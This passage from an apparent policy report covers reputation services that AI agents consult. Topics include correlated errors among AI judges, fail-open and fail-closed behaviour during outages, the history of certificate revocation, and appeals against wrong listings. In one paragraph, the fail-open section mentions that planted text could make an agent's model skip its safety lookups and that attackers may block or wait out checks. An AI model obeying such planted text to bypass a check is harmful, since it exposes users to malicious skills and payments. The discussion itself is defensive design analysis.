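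A more basic limit is that the theorem depends on competition, as for a translator who can take only one of the two jobs. When agents aren't competing for what they look up, as when thousands read the same web page, one agent's choice takes nothing away from another, and the theorem gives no reason to avoid the most accurate service. The risk of sharing a service then falls mainly on the sites and skills being judged, which can lose every visitor at once because of one mistake.

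### Different AI models make many of the same mistakes

Using several services helps a wrongly blocked skill only if some of them get it right. This is doubtful when AI models write the verdicts, as one model did for nearly all of ClawHub's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

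The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently and at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject. When the researchers simulated actual hiring, the firms did best with the latest models, which had more errors in common but were also more accurate. So a relying party shouldn't choose a worse model just because it is different.

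These tests don't measure security verdicts directly. A scanner has only a few labels to choose from, so two scanners that misjudge the same harmless skill will usually give it the same wrong label. How often they misjudge the same skills therefore matters more than whether their wrong labels match. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured this overlap for 21 AI judges that checked labels on shopping data. Each judge was a different combination of model and instructions. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones.

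Suppose two services each wrongly flag 10% of harmless skills. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same harmless skill 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). With a correlation of 0.34, this rises to about 4% (0.01 + 0.34 × 0.1 × 0.9), and with 0.53 to nearly 6%. If one service blocked an author's harmless skill, the other would then have roughly a 40% or 60% chance of blocking it too, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

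Adding more judges helps less than one would expect because their errors are correlated. If the average correlation is *r*, *n* judges are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges at 3.51 independent ones and reports that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The judges in these studies weren't scanning skills, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a developer who sees several AI-based services agree should be cautious about counting each as independent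 evidence.

### Signs that a verdict has spread

An investigator can often work out the route by comparing when each block began, how each service described the problem and when each block ended:

| Evidence | Many relying parties read one list | One service copied another | Services made the same mistake separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the blocks | Almost together, as each party updates its list | The same service repeatedly comes first | No regular order |
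| Wording of the verdicts | Identical | Often identical, including odd names or errors | Usually different |
| End of the blocks | Almost together | The copy lags behind the source or stays in place | Each service needs its own correction |

No single sign is conclusive. Two services may list a site within the same hour because both read the same public warning, and two AI models may describe a skill in similar language without any contact. Shared wording is strongest as evidence when it is arbitrary. *MalDICT* found related antivirus products by looking for labels with the same unusual formatting, then checked each pair against public information about the companies. A late removal is also good evidence, particularly if the slower service can't give its own reason for the listing.

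If doubt remains, a regulator could repeat Kaspersky's experiment and report the missing comparison. Alder would list ten of 20 harmless test pages and leave the other ten unlisted. If Birch then listed nine of Alder's ten and none of the rest, it would struggle to claim that it had judged them independently. The pages should look nothing like a real business's site. ESET noted that after Kaspersky's experiment, at least two products reportedly flagged a harmless beginner's program, "hello world", built with the same tools and settings as the test files. ESET raised the possibility that the experiment was the cause but could not say whether it was.

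## Deciding what an agent does when the service does not answer

An agent may need to open a page or make a payment while the reputation service is down, so its developers must decide in advance what it will do. An agent fails open if it goes ahead without an answer from the service, and fails closed if it stops.

Suppose agents make a million lookups an hour with one service, one item in 1,000 is harmful, and the service normally catches 80% of the harmful ones. During a three-hour outage, agents that fail open go ahead with 2,400 harmful items that the service would have caught. Agents that fail closed avoid those but also abandon 2,997,000 harmless items.

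Failing open is the default in the community plugins for VirusTotal, but at those rates it looks like the best choice only if outages are unrelated to the harmful items. An attacker who can make a lookup fail can remove the check for the item it should have caught. Web browsers had this problem with certificate checks for more than ten years.

### Why browsers ignored missing answers

A website's certificate ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, cancelling it before it expires. To detect this, a browser using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) reads the address of the authority's server from the certificate and queries that server to check whether the certificate is still valid. The server returns a signed answer, which typically remains valid for a few days.

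When browsers asked a certificate authority whether a certificate had been revoked and got no answer, they accepted the certificate anyway. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, explains why. Hotel Wi-Fi often makes guests log in on an encrypted page while blocking all other traffic, including traffic to the authority's server, so a browser that required an answer could not have opened the login page. An authority's outage would also have cut off every site that used its certificates. Langley added in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that requiring an answer would have given attackers a good reason to flood these servers with traffic.

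Langley thought the OCSP check was worthless if browsers ignored missing answers. To use a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, for instance by running a fake Wi-Fi access point, and can usually block the check from there too. He compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". It was also slow, with a median time of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second, and it showed the certificate authority which sites people visited.

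A missing answer can itself be a warning. Suppose one lookup in 1,000 concerns a harmful item whose owner always blocks the check, and ordinary network trouble stops 1% of the other lookups. Out of a million lookups, 1,000 harmful items and 9,990 harmless ones get no answer, so an item without an answer has about a 9% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.1% for items in general. If the whole service is down, every lookup fails and the chance stays at 0.1%. A single agent may be unable to tell an outage from interference, but its developer can check whether lookups are failing across 100,000 agents at once, which suggests an outage, or only on one user's network, which suggests interference.

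Most people who attack agents are in a weaker position than Langley's attacker. He made an exception for signed programs that arrive by email, because the sender seldom controls the recipient's network and so usually can't block the check. Much the same is true of the author of a malicious skill, so a lookup that fails open still offers real protection against such skills. The author could, however, wait for an outage or try to cause one. If the AI model decides when to make lookups, planted text might also cause it to skip them, which is a good reason to put the lookup in ordinary software that the model can't switch off.

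### Macs that kept waiting

Apple moved towards live checks while browser makers were moving away from them. Macs apparently used to store a local database of revoked developer certificates, which Apple at one time updated every couple of weeks, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS has checked app signatures online for over 2 years* (2020). By late 2019, macOS instead made an OCSP check when a user opened an application signed with a developer's certificate. This let Apple block malicious software within minutes, but mistakes also took effect quickly, as when someone accidentally revoked the certificate for some old HP printer software (The Eclectic Light Company, *Last Week on My Mac*, 2020).

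On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, applications on Macs around the world began taking minutes to open or failing to open. According to Daring Fireball's *MacOS Big Sur Launch Overwhelmed Apple’s CDN* (2020), demand for the new system had overwhelmed Apple's delivery network, and the OCSP server had stopped responding. Lawler (2020), in *Apple’s Gatekeeper Issues Might Have Slowed Down Your Mac Earlier*, reported that the problems lasted about half an hour, while The Eclectic Light Company reported several hours.

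Apple had designed the check to fail open, so a Mac that was offline or blocked from reaching the server opened applications unchecked. But the design apparently made no allowance for a server that was reachable but never replied, so Macs kept waiting. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer quoted in *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), found that blocking the connection fixed the problem.

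An agent needs a time limit on each reputation lookup because delays add up during an outage. If it opens 12 pages on an errand and waits 30 seconds for each lookup, the outage adds six minutes. A one-second limit reduces this to 12 seconds. A much shorter limit could make the agent discard good answers that arrive slowly.

Four days after the incident, Apple promised that within a year it would add encryption, "strong protections against server failure" and a way for users to opt out. Nine months later, The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) found no sign of the opt-out and no announcement about encryption. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* now describes an encrypted connection that is "resilient to server failures", but only for notarisation, a separate check for known malware.

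### Sending the list in advance

Browser makers avoided the problem by sending revocations to the browser before it needed them. Chrome's developers compile a list of important revocations each day and deliver it through the browser's update system. To hide a revocation, an attacker has to block a user's updates continuously from the moment the certificate is revoked, which is much harder than blocking one check during the attack. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* notes that someone who downloaded the list on a trusted network is still protected on a hostile one if the list already included the revocation.

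Chrome's list covers only about 1% of revocations, or 35,000 out of four million, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Mozilla wanted Firefox to have all of them, because about half of revocations come without a stated reason and nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. Mozilla's system, CRLite, compresses the certificate authorities' 300 megabytes of lists into an average of 300 kilobytes of downloads a day, and Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours. As CRLite replaced OCSP, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 milliseconds to 40.

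Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak, on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who was visiting which site, but the law could have compelled it to collect them. Dropping the service also simplified its systems. Google's certificate authority postponed its own OCSP shutdown to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop depending on the service (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

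If the service sends its list in advance, an outage makes the agent's information older but doesn't remove it. If Mozilla's servers failed for six hours, the oldest copies of the list would be 18 hours old instead of 12. A list sent in advance would suit skills, which tend to stay in a registry for months. Safe Browsing's live check, with a local list as a fallback, works better for short-lived phishing pages.

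Langley also suggested certificates that last only a few days, so that a revoked one soon expires by itself. A registry could put the same kind of time limit on its approvals of skills. If each approval lasted 72 hours and agents renewed it daily, the registry could be down for 48 hours before any agent lost a valid approval. However, an agent cut off from the registry could keep using a skill for up to three days after the registry withdrew its approval.

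### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

A rating system can also fail in a way that stops the traffic it rates. Cloudflare gives requests to its customers' websites a bot score, which estimates whether they are automated, and customers set their own rules for handling them. On 18 November 2025, a fault in this scoring system cut off many of those websites for about three hours (Cloudflare, 2025).

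The model that calculates the scores relies on a file of "features", the traits it uses to recognise bots. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every few minutes to keep up with attackers. At 11:05 UTC, its engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began returning duplicate entries. The software that carries customers' traffic had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Visitors began to see error pages at 11:28.

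Cloudflare's engineers had trouble finding the cause. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, particularly when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down by coincidence. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic with an earlier version. The last services recovered at 17:06.

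Some customers were on an older version of the traffic software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Those with rules against bots therefore turned away large numbers of human visitors. Software that consults a score needs a separate value for "no score", or a failure can look like a very bad rating.

Two other Cloudflare products responded differently. The company's email filter failed open, so when it lost access to a source of reputation data on network addresses, it kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately. Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers. Cloudflare Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed for new logins, refusing most of them, but left existing sessions alone.

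Cloudflare meant the score to inform its customers' decisions. But the scoring ran inside the software that carried the traffic, so when the scoring crashed, it shut out visitors no customer had chosen to block. If the scoring had run separately, the traffic software could have continued with the last working file or let requests through unscored. Cloudflare said it would check its own files as strictly as it checks data from users, add more switches to turn off features across its network, and review how each part of the software fails. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

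### Choosing by action

Agents' actions vary widely in risk, so one rule would not suit them all. For each action, a developer can compare the expected loss from going ahead unchecked with the cost of waiting. If one in 100 unchecked skills is malicious and would do $2,000 of damage, installing one costs $20 on average, which is probably more than the user would lose by waiting three hours. If one page in 1,000 is harmful and would do $5 of damage to an agent that can only read, the expected loss from reading a page is half a cent.

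The choices below follow from that comparison. The ages are rough judgements, and a developer with data on actual losses should adjust them.

| Action | Oldest cached verdict to rely on | What to do without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | 30 minutes | Proceed, but only read |
| Installing code | 24 hours, for exactly the same files | Stop, and try again when the service is back |
| Sending money | None | Ask a person, and stop if nobody replies |
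| An urgent task where delay does harm | 7 days | Proceed with the smallest step that prevents the harm, and alert a person |

**Reading a public page.** An old clean verdict is weak evidence that a page is still safe, so the table applies the 30-minute limit that Google sets for unsafe verdicts to clean ones too. Planted text could still mislead the agent, so while the service is down, the agent should have no access to passwords or private files and should not sign in, fill in forms or open addresses it has composed itself.

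When an agent is about to install code and the service does not answer, a clean verdict from yesterday still applies to an identical file unless someone has since discovered a problem. Without a verdict, waiting usually does little harm, while a malicious program can steal data within seconds and will still be installed when the service returns. Asking the user would not help much, because few people can judge whether code is safe.

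If the reputation service does not answer when an agent is about to send money, the agent should ask the user whether to go ahead, showing the payee's name, the amount and the fact that the check did not run. Payments are often hard to reverse, and a criminal may have taken over a shop since the service last cleared it, but the user may well know the payee. For regular bills, the user can approve payments to one account in advance, up to a set limit.

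Some tasks are too urgent to wait for the service to answer. Suppose an agent that looks after a frail man's house finds on a freezing night that the heating has failed. It can rely on a week-old verdict on a repair firm, since few firms turn fraudulent within a week. If it has no verdict on any available firm, it can book a visit without paying in advance and call the man's daughter. The user or developer must define in advance what counts as urgent, because fraudsters often claim urgency too.

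The table assumes a general outage. If lookups fail for one agent while the developer's other agents get answers, interference is more likely. That agent should then stop even ordinary reading until it can connect another way.

### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators already supervise some suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It lets supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical after considering its importance to the financial system, its role in essential activities and the available alternatives, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). A lead overseer can then demand information, inspect the supplier and issue recommendations, and the law allows fines in some circumstances.

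In the UK, the Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and client firms informed during major incidents (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). A designated reputation service would probably have to show how it tests updates and restores service after a failure. It would probably also have to warn banks promptly when its verdicts were unavailable or unreliable.

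Neither regime has designated a company specifically for running a reputation service. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 suppliers, including Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Cloudflare. The UK's first four designations, in force since 13 July 2026, cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Google sells Web Risk through Google Cloud, so overseers might be able to examine Web Risk if enough banks came to depend on it. But UK oversight covers only "the systemic services provided to the financial sector", according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

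AI model developers may come under DORA first. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but announced no designation and gave no timetable.

Under both regimes, financial firms remain responsible for the risks their suppliers create. Business Quarter notes that firms must also consider AI developers they depend on indirectly, through another software supplier. A bank should take the same care with a reputation service it reaches only through its agents' developer, and should have its own plan for when that service is down.

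Designation would do little for a shop that a service had wrongly listed. The FCA says its oversight covers only the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to financial firms, and an operator can deliver wrong verdicts without any interruption in service.

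## Getting a wrong listing corrected

On 21 June 2023, a user told the developer of soupault, a program for building websites, that its website would not open. The site worked for the developer, who traced the problem to Quad9, a service that translates domain names into network addresses. Quad9 was refusing to look up soupault.app because a security company, Bfore.ai, had reported it as malicious. According to soupault's *Mistaken for malware* (2023), Quad9 made the block look like a fault at the site, so most visitors would probably just have waited for it to come back.

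An owner in this position has to find out about the listing, learn the reason, show that the fault is absent or fixed, get a decision, and wait for other services to remove their copies. The operator has to review the appeal, but the owner bears nearly all of the remaining burden.

### Finding out

Whenever Google adds a site to Safe Browsing, its list of unsafe sites, it notifies the owner through Search Console, its tool for people who run websites. An owner who has never registered with Search Console will miss the message.

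Chrome's newest warnings may be harder for site owners to discover. In October 2026, Google introduced a milder warning for "suspicious" sites, which resemble known malicious ones but are less certain to be harmful. Only people who have turned on Chrome's Enhanced Protection see it, but Google counted more than a billion of them in 2025. *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Google's announcement does not explain how owners would learn that their site had been flagged or have a mistaken warning reviewed. Google expects to show more warnings this way, and because the evidence for them is weaker, more of them will probably be wrong.

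Agents that avoid a shop leave no complaint, so its owner can detect the problem only from a fall in orders. Suppose a shop averages two orders a day from agents, and a wrong listing stops 30% of them. Over 22 days, the shop would receive about 31 orders instead of 44. The gap would take that long to reach twice the normal random variation, so the owner might need three weeks to be reasonably sure that something was wrong. A shop that averages 200 such orders a day could notice on the first day.

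Owners can look up their own addresses regularly, but they have to know which services agents consult. An agent's developer could help with little effort by having the agent tell its user, "I skipped this shop because this service lists it as dangerous." A user who knows the shop could then alert the owner.

### The Immich listings

Immich is an open-source program for storing photos on one's own server. Its team uses the domain immich.cloud for internal tools and for previews, which are temporary copies of the program for testing proposed changes. In October 2025, browsers began showing Google's full-page danger warning on all the domain's sites. *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) gives the team's account.

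After a few days, the team realised that the warning would not go away by itself and created a Google account to use Search Console. It listed preview pages that Google said were trying to "trick users into doing something dangerous". Those pages had apparently led Google to flag the whole domain. To request a review, the team had to explain how it had fixed the problem, and Google warned that requesting one without a fix would make later reviews slower. The team had nothing to fix, so it replied that the pages were its own product on its own domain. Google cleared the domain a day or two later, then flagged it again as soon as the team created another preview.

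The team's best guess was that Google had found the preview's address in a public GitHub comment, visited the page and judged it deceptive. Rasmussen reports no explanation from Google beyond the notices in Search Console. The team decided to move the previews to a separate domain, and It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* confirms that the team moved away from its .cloud addresses.

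This account gives only one side. Some readers wondered whether outsiders had used the previews to host phishing pages. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, a team member replied that previews do not work for changes submitted from outsiders' copies of the code, which makes abuse less likely. Rasmussen was probably wrong, however, that Search Console was the only way to get a review, because Buttondown's *Fixing a "suspicious link" warning in Gmail* directs customers to a public Google form for reporting mistaken warnings.

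Google reviewed the listing quickly and removed it, but the cause remained, so Immich had to reorganise its own sites to avoid a third listing. Another site owner in the same discussion complained that Google's clearance email said his domain "no longer contains harmful links or downloads", although he insisted it never had. An agent that kept such a message in its memory could reasonably treat the site as having once been harmful.

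An operator that can identify the listings a bug produced should reverse them all without waiting for appeals. Google did this in March 2013, when it mistakenly listed hosting providers instead of infected subdomains and removed the listings within a day. In August 2026, Google admitted that a bug had made it label hundreds of sites on Blogger, its blogging service, as malware. It promised a fix but advised owners to request reviews, according to TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive*. *Google Restores Blogger Sites After Malware False Positives* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Google was restoring the sites.

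### Learning the reason

Bfore.ai gave soupault's developer no reason for the listing, so he had to investigate every fault he could imagine. He checked his code and hosting account and found neither compromised. On VirusTotal, one Bitdefender engine flagged the Linux version of his program as Mirai malware. He monitored the program on a clean machine and compared it with samples of Mirai, but found no resemblance.

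The developer then wrote to the companies. Quad9 answered the same day and promised to remove the block within four hours. Bfore.ai removed its flag within a day, but insisted that it "was not a false positive" and that the flag would return if its system saw the same signals. Bitdefender never replied, though its detection disappeared within two weeks. On 8 July, after his post had become popular on a programmers' forum, Bfore.ai admitted the mistake. An unrelated malicious site at the same hosting company had triggered the listing, not his work on Mirai. He might never have learned this if he had complained only in private.

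Most owners of wrongly flagged sites will also have to write to several companies. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* lists separate addresses for the vendors whose verdicts it displays. A vendor's reply can show where the problem started. Hexacorn's *Detect me not* reports that when the site's owner emailed a vendor called CRDF, the company said it had listed his domain because of a VirusTotal report about a demonstration file he had posted in 2015.

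Operators have a reason to be secretive. *My experience being blocked by Google Safe Browsing* (2022), whose author had worked on spam and fraud, calls the lack of transparency "a feature, not a bug", because attackers can use what they learn to evade the system. But this is mainly a reason to hide how the operator detects a fault. An owner whose site has been hacked can't easily fix it without knowing which page contains the fake login form. Telling a criminal the same thing reveals little, since the criminal put the form there.

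### Appeals at ClawHub

When ClawHub began using VirusTotal in February 2026, OpenClaw warned of "some false positives initially" and invited authors to appeal by email. ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* says a publisher who gets an email about a malicious version can now download the scan results, fix the skill and upload a new version. OpenClaw's *API and trust* says owners can also ask for a rescan or, in some cases, submit an appeal.

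ClawHub publishes the reasons for its labels. In March 2026, it labelled a security skill suspicious, with medium confidence, because the skill's instructions referred to stored credentials and other programs that the publisher had not declared (ClawHub, 2026). The publisher could respond by declaring them. ClawHub also named the AI model that produced the verdict.

In *False positive*, a publisher called iret77 complained publicly that ClawHub still labelled the skill clawsy suspicious after the code that triggered the label had been removed. Clawsy connects OpenClaw to a Mac application that can take screenshots and use the camera. iret77 believed that the scanners had reacted to installation scripts in earlier versions and that version 0.9.34 contained only documentation. iret77 made a second request for version 0.9.35, which had been reduced to two text files.

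The publisher may be right about the cause, but removing the scripts left some risk because the instructions in version 0.9.34 still included a command that downloads a script from GitHub and runs it immediately. ClawHub's rules, in OpenClaw's *API and trust*, prohibit such commands if nobody can readily review what they run. The script was public, so a reviewer could reasonably have decided either way. If the flag had named the version and the behaviour it concerned, iret77 would have known whether to ask for a rescan or rewrite the command.

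### Attackers appeal too

Criminals also want their sites removed from blocklists. Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] Who Pays to Clear a Phishing Warning?*, reports that the security company Infoblox found a service advertising domain monitoring and help with removing warnings, starting at about $80 per domain per month. Wes found no evidence of a successful removal, but a criminal who has already sent out thousands of phishing links has an obvious reason to pay.

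A clean rescan does not prove that such a site is safe. Infoblox's *Dark Side of the PhaaS* (2026) describes phishing kits that target people whose phones have been stolen and filter out scanners. Such a kit could show Google's scanner a harmless page and victims a fake login form. If an organisation has itself confirmed the phishing, Wes advises it to keep its own block when an outside warning disappears, and to treat the disappearance only as a reason to check the site again.

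Rescans are still valuable, particularly for owners who never appeal. When Google began automatically rescanning malware sites in May 2008, it found that 115,000 of the more than 225,000 on its list were no longer unsafe. The rescans also cut the median time compromised sites spent on the list from 90 days to between 15 and 20. Most of those sites had probably been dangerous once, so these figures do not measure how long wrong listings last.

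If a site repeatedly switches between safe and harmful behaviour, Google also stops its owner from requesting another review through Search Console for 30 days. Search Engine Journal reports that the rule targets deliberate offenders and exempts sites that are repeatedly hacked. An honest site that Google flags, clears and flags again could look much like a deliberate offender from outside, so a person should check the evidence before Google blocks further review requests.

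### Suing the operator in the United States

An owner who sues in the United States will probably face a defence under section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Decency Act. That section protects providers of an "interactive computer service" from liability for giving others the technical means to restrict access to material the provider considers objectionable.

In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a maker of advertising software sued Kaspersky for blocking its programs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that Kaspersky was protected from the suit because it provided an interactive computer service and its blocking software was a means of restricting access. The court considered the service interactive because customers' software connected to Kaspersky's servers for updates. A reputation service that sends verdicts to agents would probably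 qualify for the same reasons. One judge worried that a company could use this protection to block its competitors.

That issue arose when the security company Malwarebytes labelled programs by a competitor, Enigma, as potentially unwanted and quarantined them. The trial court dismissed Enigma's suit under section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in 2019, holding that section 230 does not protect blocking driven by hostility to competition. In the blog post *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this "a terrible ruling" and objects to treating competitors differently. The exception could help a rival reputation service, but not an ink shop, because the shop doesn't compete with the operator.

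The trial court then dismissed the case again, this time because it considered the labels "malicious" and "threat" opinions. The Ninth Circuit reversed in June 2023, holding that the labels were statements of fact that could support a claim for false advertising, as Winston & Strawn's *Potential Lanham Act Reverberations* (2023) explains. The majority reasoned that a program either contains malicious files or does not. Goldman replied in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, "Threats lie on a spectrum." The ruling may lead operators to choose vaguer labels, such as "suspicious", which are harder to disprove in court but also harder for an owner to act on.

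In June 2024, the trial court refused to dismiss Enigma's claims for false advertising, deceptive business practices and interference with its business, according to *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?* (2024). Malwarebytes had argued that its labels were not advertising. Goldman's *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* describes the theory against Malwarebytes, which is that a free trial flagging competitors as threats may persuade people to buy the full version. The Northern District of California's order in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024) gave Malwarebytes until 20 June to answer the complaint. The case had reached that court in 2017, and the parties were still arguing over whether it could proceed.

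Even a successful suit may be worth very little. The email marketer e360 sued Spamhaus, a non-profit that publishes a blocklist of spammers, for defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus responded at first, then withdrew and let e360 win by default. The trial court awarded e360 $11,715,000. In 2007 the Seventh Circuit upheld the default but cancelled the award and an injunction, because an affidavit from e360 was not enough to prove its losses (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007). The trial court then awarded e360 $27,002, which the appeals court reduced to $3 in 2011 (Justia, *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project*, 2011). Most of e360's evidence had been late or inadmissible, and it had calculated lost revenue instead of lost profit, according to Pinsent Masons' *spamhaus award reduced from 11m to 3*. Because Spamhaus had defaulted, the courts never had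 to decide whether e360 deserved its listing.

A shop that agents had avoided would find it especially hard to prove lost profit, because it would need the developers' records showing that agents had skipped it. If it lost $10,000 in orders for goods that would have cost $8,000, it could claim only about $2,000.

### Which EU duties apply

The EU's Digital Services Act requires explanations mainly from companies that store what other people publish. Under Article 17, hosting services that remove or restrict a user's content because it is illegal or breaks their terms must explain the facts, the rule they applied and whether they used automated means. Article 20 requires online platforms, which also make the content public, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and not to decide them by automated means alone. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20 but not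 from Article 17.

A registry such as ClawHub stores its publishers' skills, so these duties could apply if it offers its service in the EU. Blocking a download is clearly a restriction, but a warning label may not be one if the skill remains just as visible and available.

A service that only rates other people's websites does not have the same duties to their owners as a service that hosts them. If Google removes an EU blogger's site from Blogger, it has duties towards the blogger that it does not have towards Immich when it lists immich.cloud on Safe Browsing, even if it makes the same kind of mistake in both cases. An agent's developer who wants to challenge a place on a bot list has much the same problem as Immich.

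EU data protection law may fill part of the gap for individuals. People can ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected, and they have rights against purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes such a decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. A freelance translator whose website bears her name could try the same argument against a reputation service that agents obey. She would have to show that the listing concerned her personally and affected her significantly. A company could not use this argument.

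### Credit reporting as a model

Lenders consult credit agencies about people who never chose to deal with those agencies, much as agents consult reputation services about websites. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act gives those people rights that wrongly listed owners mostly lack:

| Step | What the Act requires | What an equivalent rule would mean for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must say so and name the agency | The agent's developer would disclose that a verdict had caused a block |
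| Seeing the file | The agency must show people the information it holds about them | The operator would show the owner the listed item and the evidence |
| Disputing an error | The agency must investigate for free, normally within 30 days, and delete what it cannot verify | The operator would have to decide by a deadline |
| Preventing a repeat | The agency may restore a deleted item only if its source certifies it, and must tell the person | Immich would have received notice and a fresh check before its second listing |
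| Correcting copies | If the person asks, the agency must notify recipients of the report from the past six months, or two years for employers | The operator would notify the services and developers that had received the listing |

The Act covers reports on individual consumers, so it offers a model for correcting listings of websites or skills but no legal remedy. Its most useful rule for agents is that a party relying on a report must disclose a refusal, since the owner of the refused website or skill may have no other way to find out.

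Thirty days would be too long. An honest shop could lose a month's sales, and Google and Quad9 can settle some cases within two days. Applying the rule on unverified information to phishing sites is also risky, since a criminal could hide the page from reviewers until the deadline passed. If the operator can't reach a decision in time, it should replace the block with a restriction, such as read-only access.

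Credit law also offers a precedent for giving reasons without revealing the method. When agencies disclose a credit score, they usually list the main factors that lowered it, such as late payments, but they can keep the formula secret.

### Minimum terms for a correction process

Someone choosing or regulating a reputation service could require at least the following. The time limits are judgements based on the few cases above, and a service with many appeals might need more staff to meet the limits.

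1. **Notice.** The operator emails the site's published contact or the skill's publisher when it lists an item, and anyone can look up a listing without an account.
2. **Reasons.** The notice names the exact page or version, the kind of fault, when the operator last saw it and which service supplied the entry. The detection method can stay secret.
3. **A free appeal.** The owner proves control of the site, for example by adding a file to it, and can answer that there was never a fault to fix. Proof of control is not proof of honesty, so reviewers should also visit from networks that the owner won't recognise.
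4. **A decision within two days.** If the owner disputes an automated decision, a person reviews it. If the evidence is still unclear at the deadline, a restriction replaces the block.
5. **A correction that travels.** The operator publishes the removal in its feed, marks it as "error" or "fixed", and notifies recipients of the original listing, because a slow copy can do more damage than its source.
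6. **Protection against relisting.** After an error, the operator needs new evidence and a human check before listing the same item for the same reason.

Operators should publish the number of appeals, the share they uphold, the share of removals that correct their own mistakes, and how many of those items they list again within 30 days. They should also publish the median time to delist and the time within which they settle 90% of cases, with separate figures for errors and repaired sites. Google used to publish charts of how quickly owners cleaned up their sites after a notice, but an owner disputing a listing needs to know how quickly Google responds. Google last updated the charts in September 2023 and, according to its *Safe Browsing site status*, archived the overview page in January 2025.

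The reported correction time also depends on whether it is measured from the listing or from the appeal. Suppose a service wrongly lists 100 sites. Sixty owners find out after ten days, appeal, and get their sites delisted a day later. The other 40 never find out, and their listings expire after 90 days. The median time from appeal to delisting is one day, but the average wrong listing lasts nearly 43 days. An operator can find some of those 40 sites by regularly rechecking a random sample of its list, and an auditor could do the same.

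## Recognising pressure to block for reasons other than safety

Quad9, the domain-name service that blocked soupault's website by mistake, also spent about two and a half years under court orders to block a website over a music album. The court that issued the first order held that Quad9 already screened websites for danger, so it could reasonably be expected to check this one for piracy.

An operator may spend years building a system that finds dangerous sites and delivers verdicts to agents. Adding another site to the blocklist then takes almost no work, which attracts people who want a site blocked for reasons other than safety. Suppose a record company wants agents to avoid a pirate site, and each legal demand costs $1,000. Sending demands to 500 agent developers would cost $500,000, and some would refuse. Sending one to a reputation service whose verdicts they all follow would cost $1,000.

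The operator has little reason to resist. Adding the entry takes a minute, a lawsuit can take years, and the site's owner is usually not a customer. Operators may therefore give in to demands they could have defeated in court.

### Courts and rights holders

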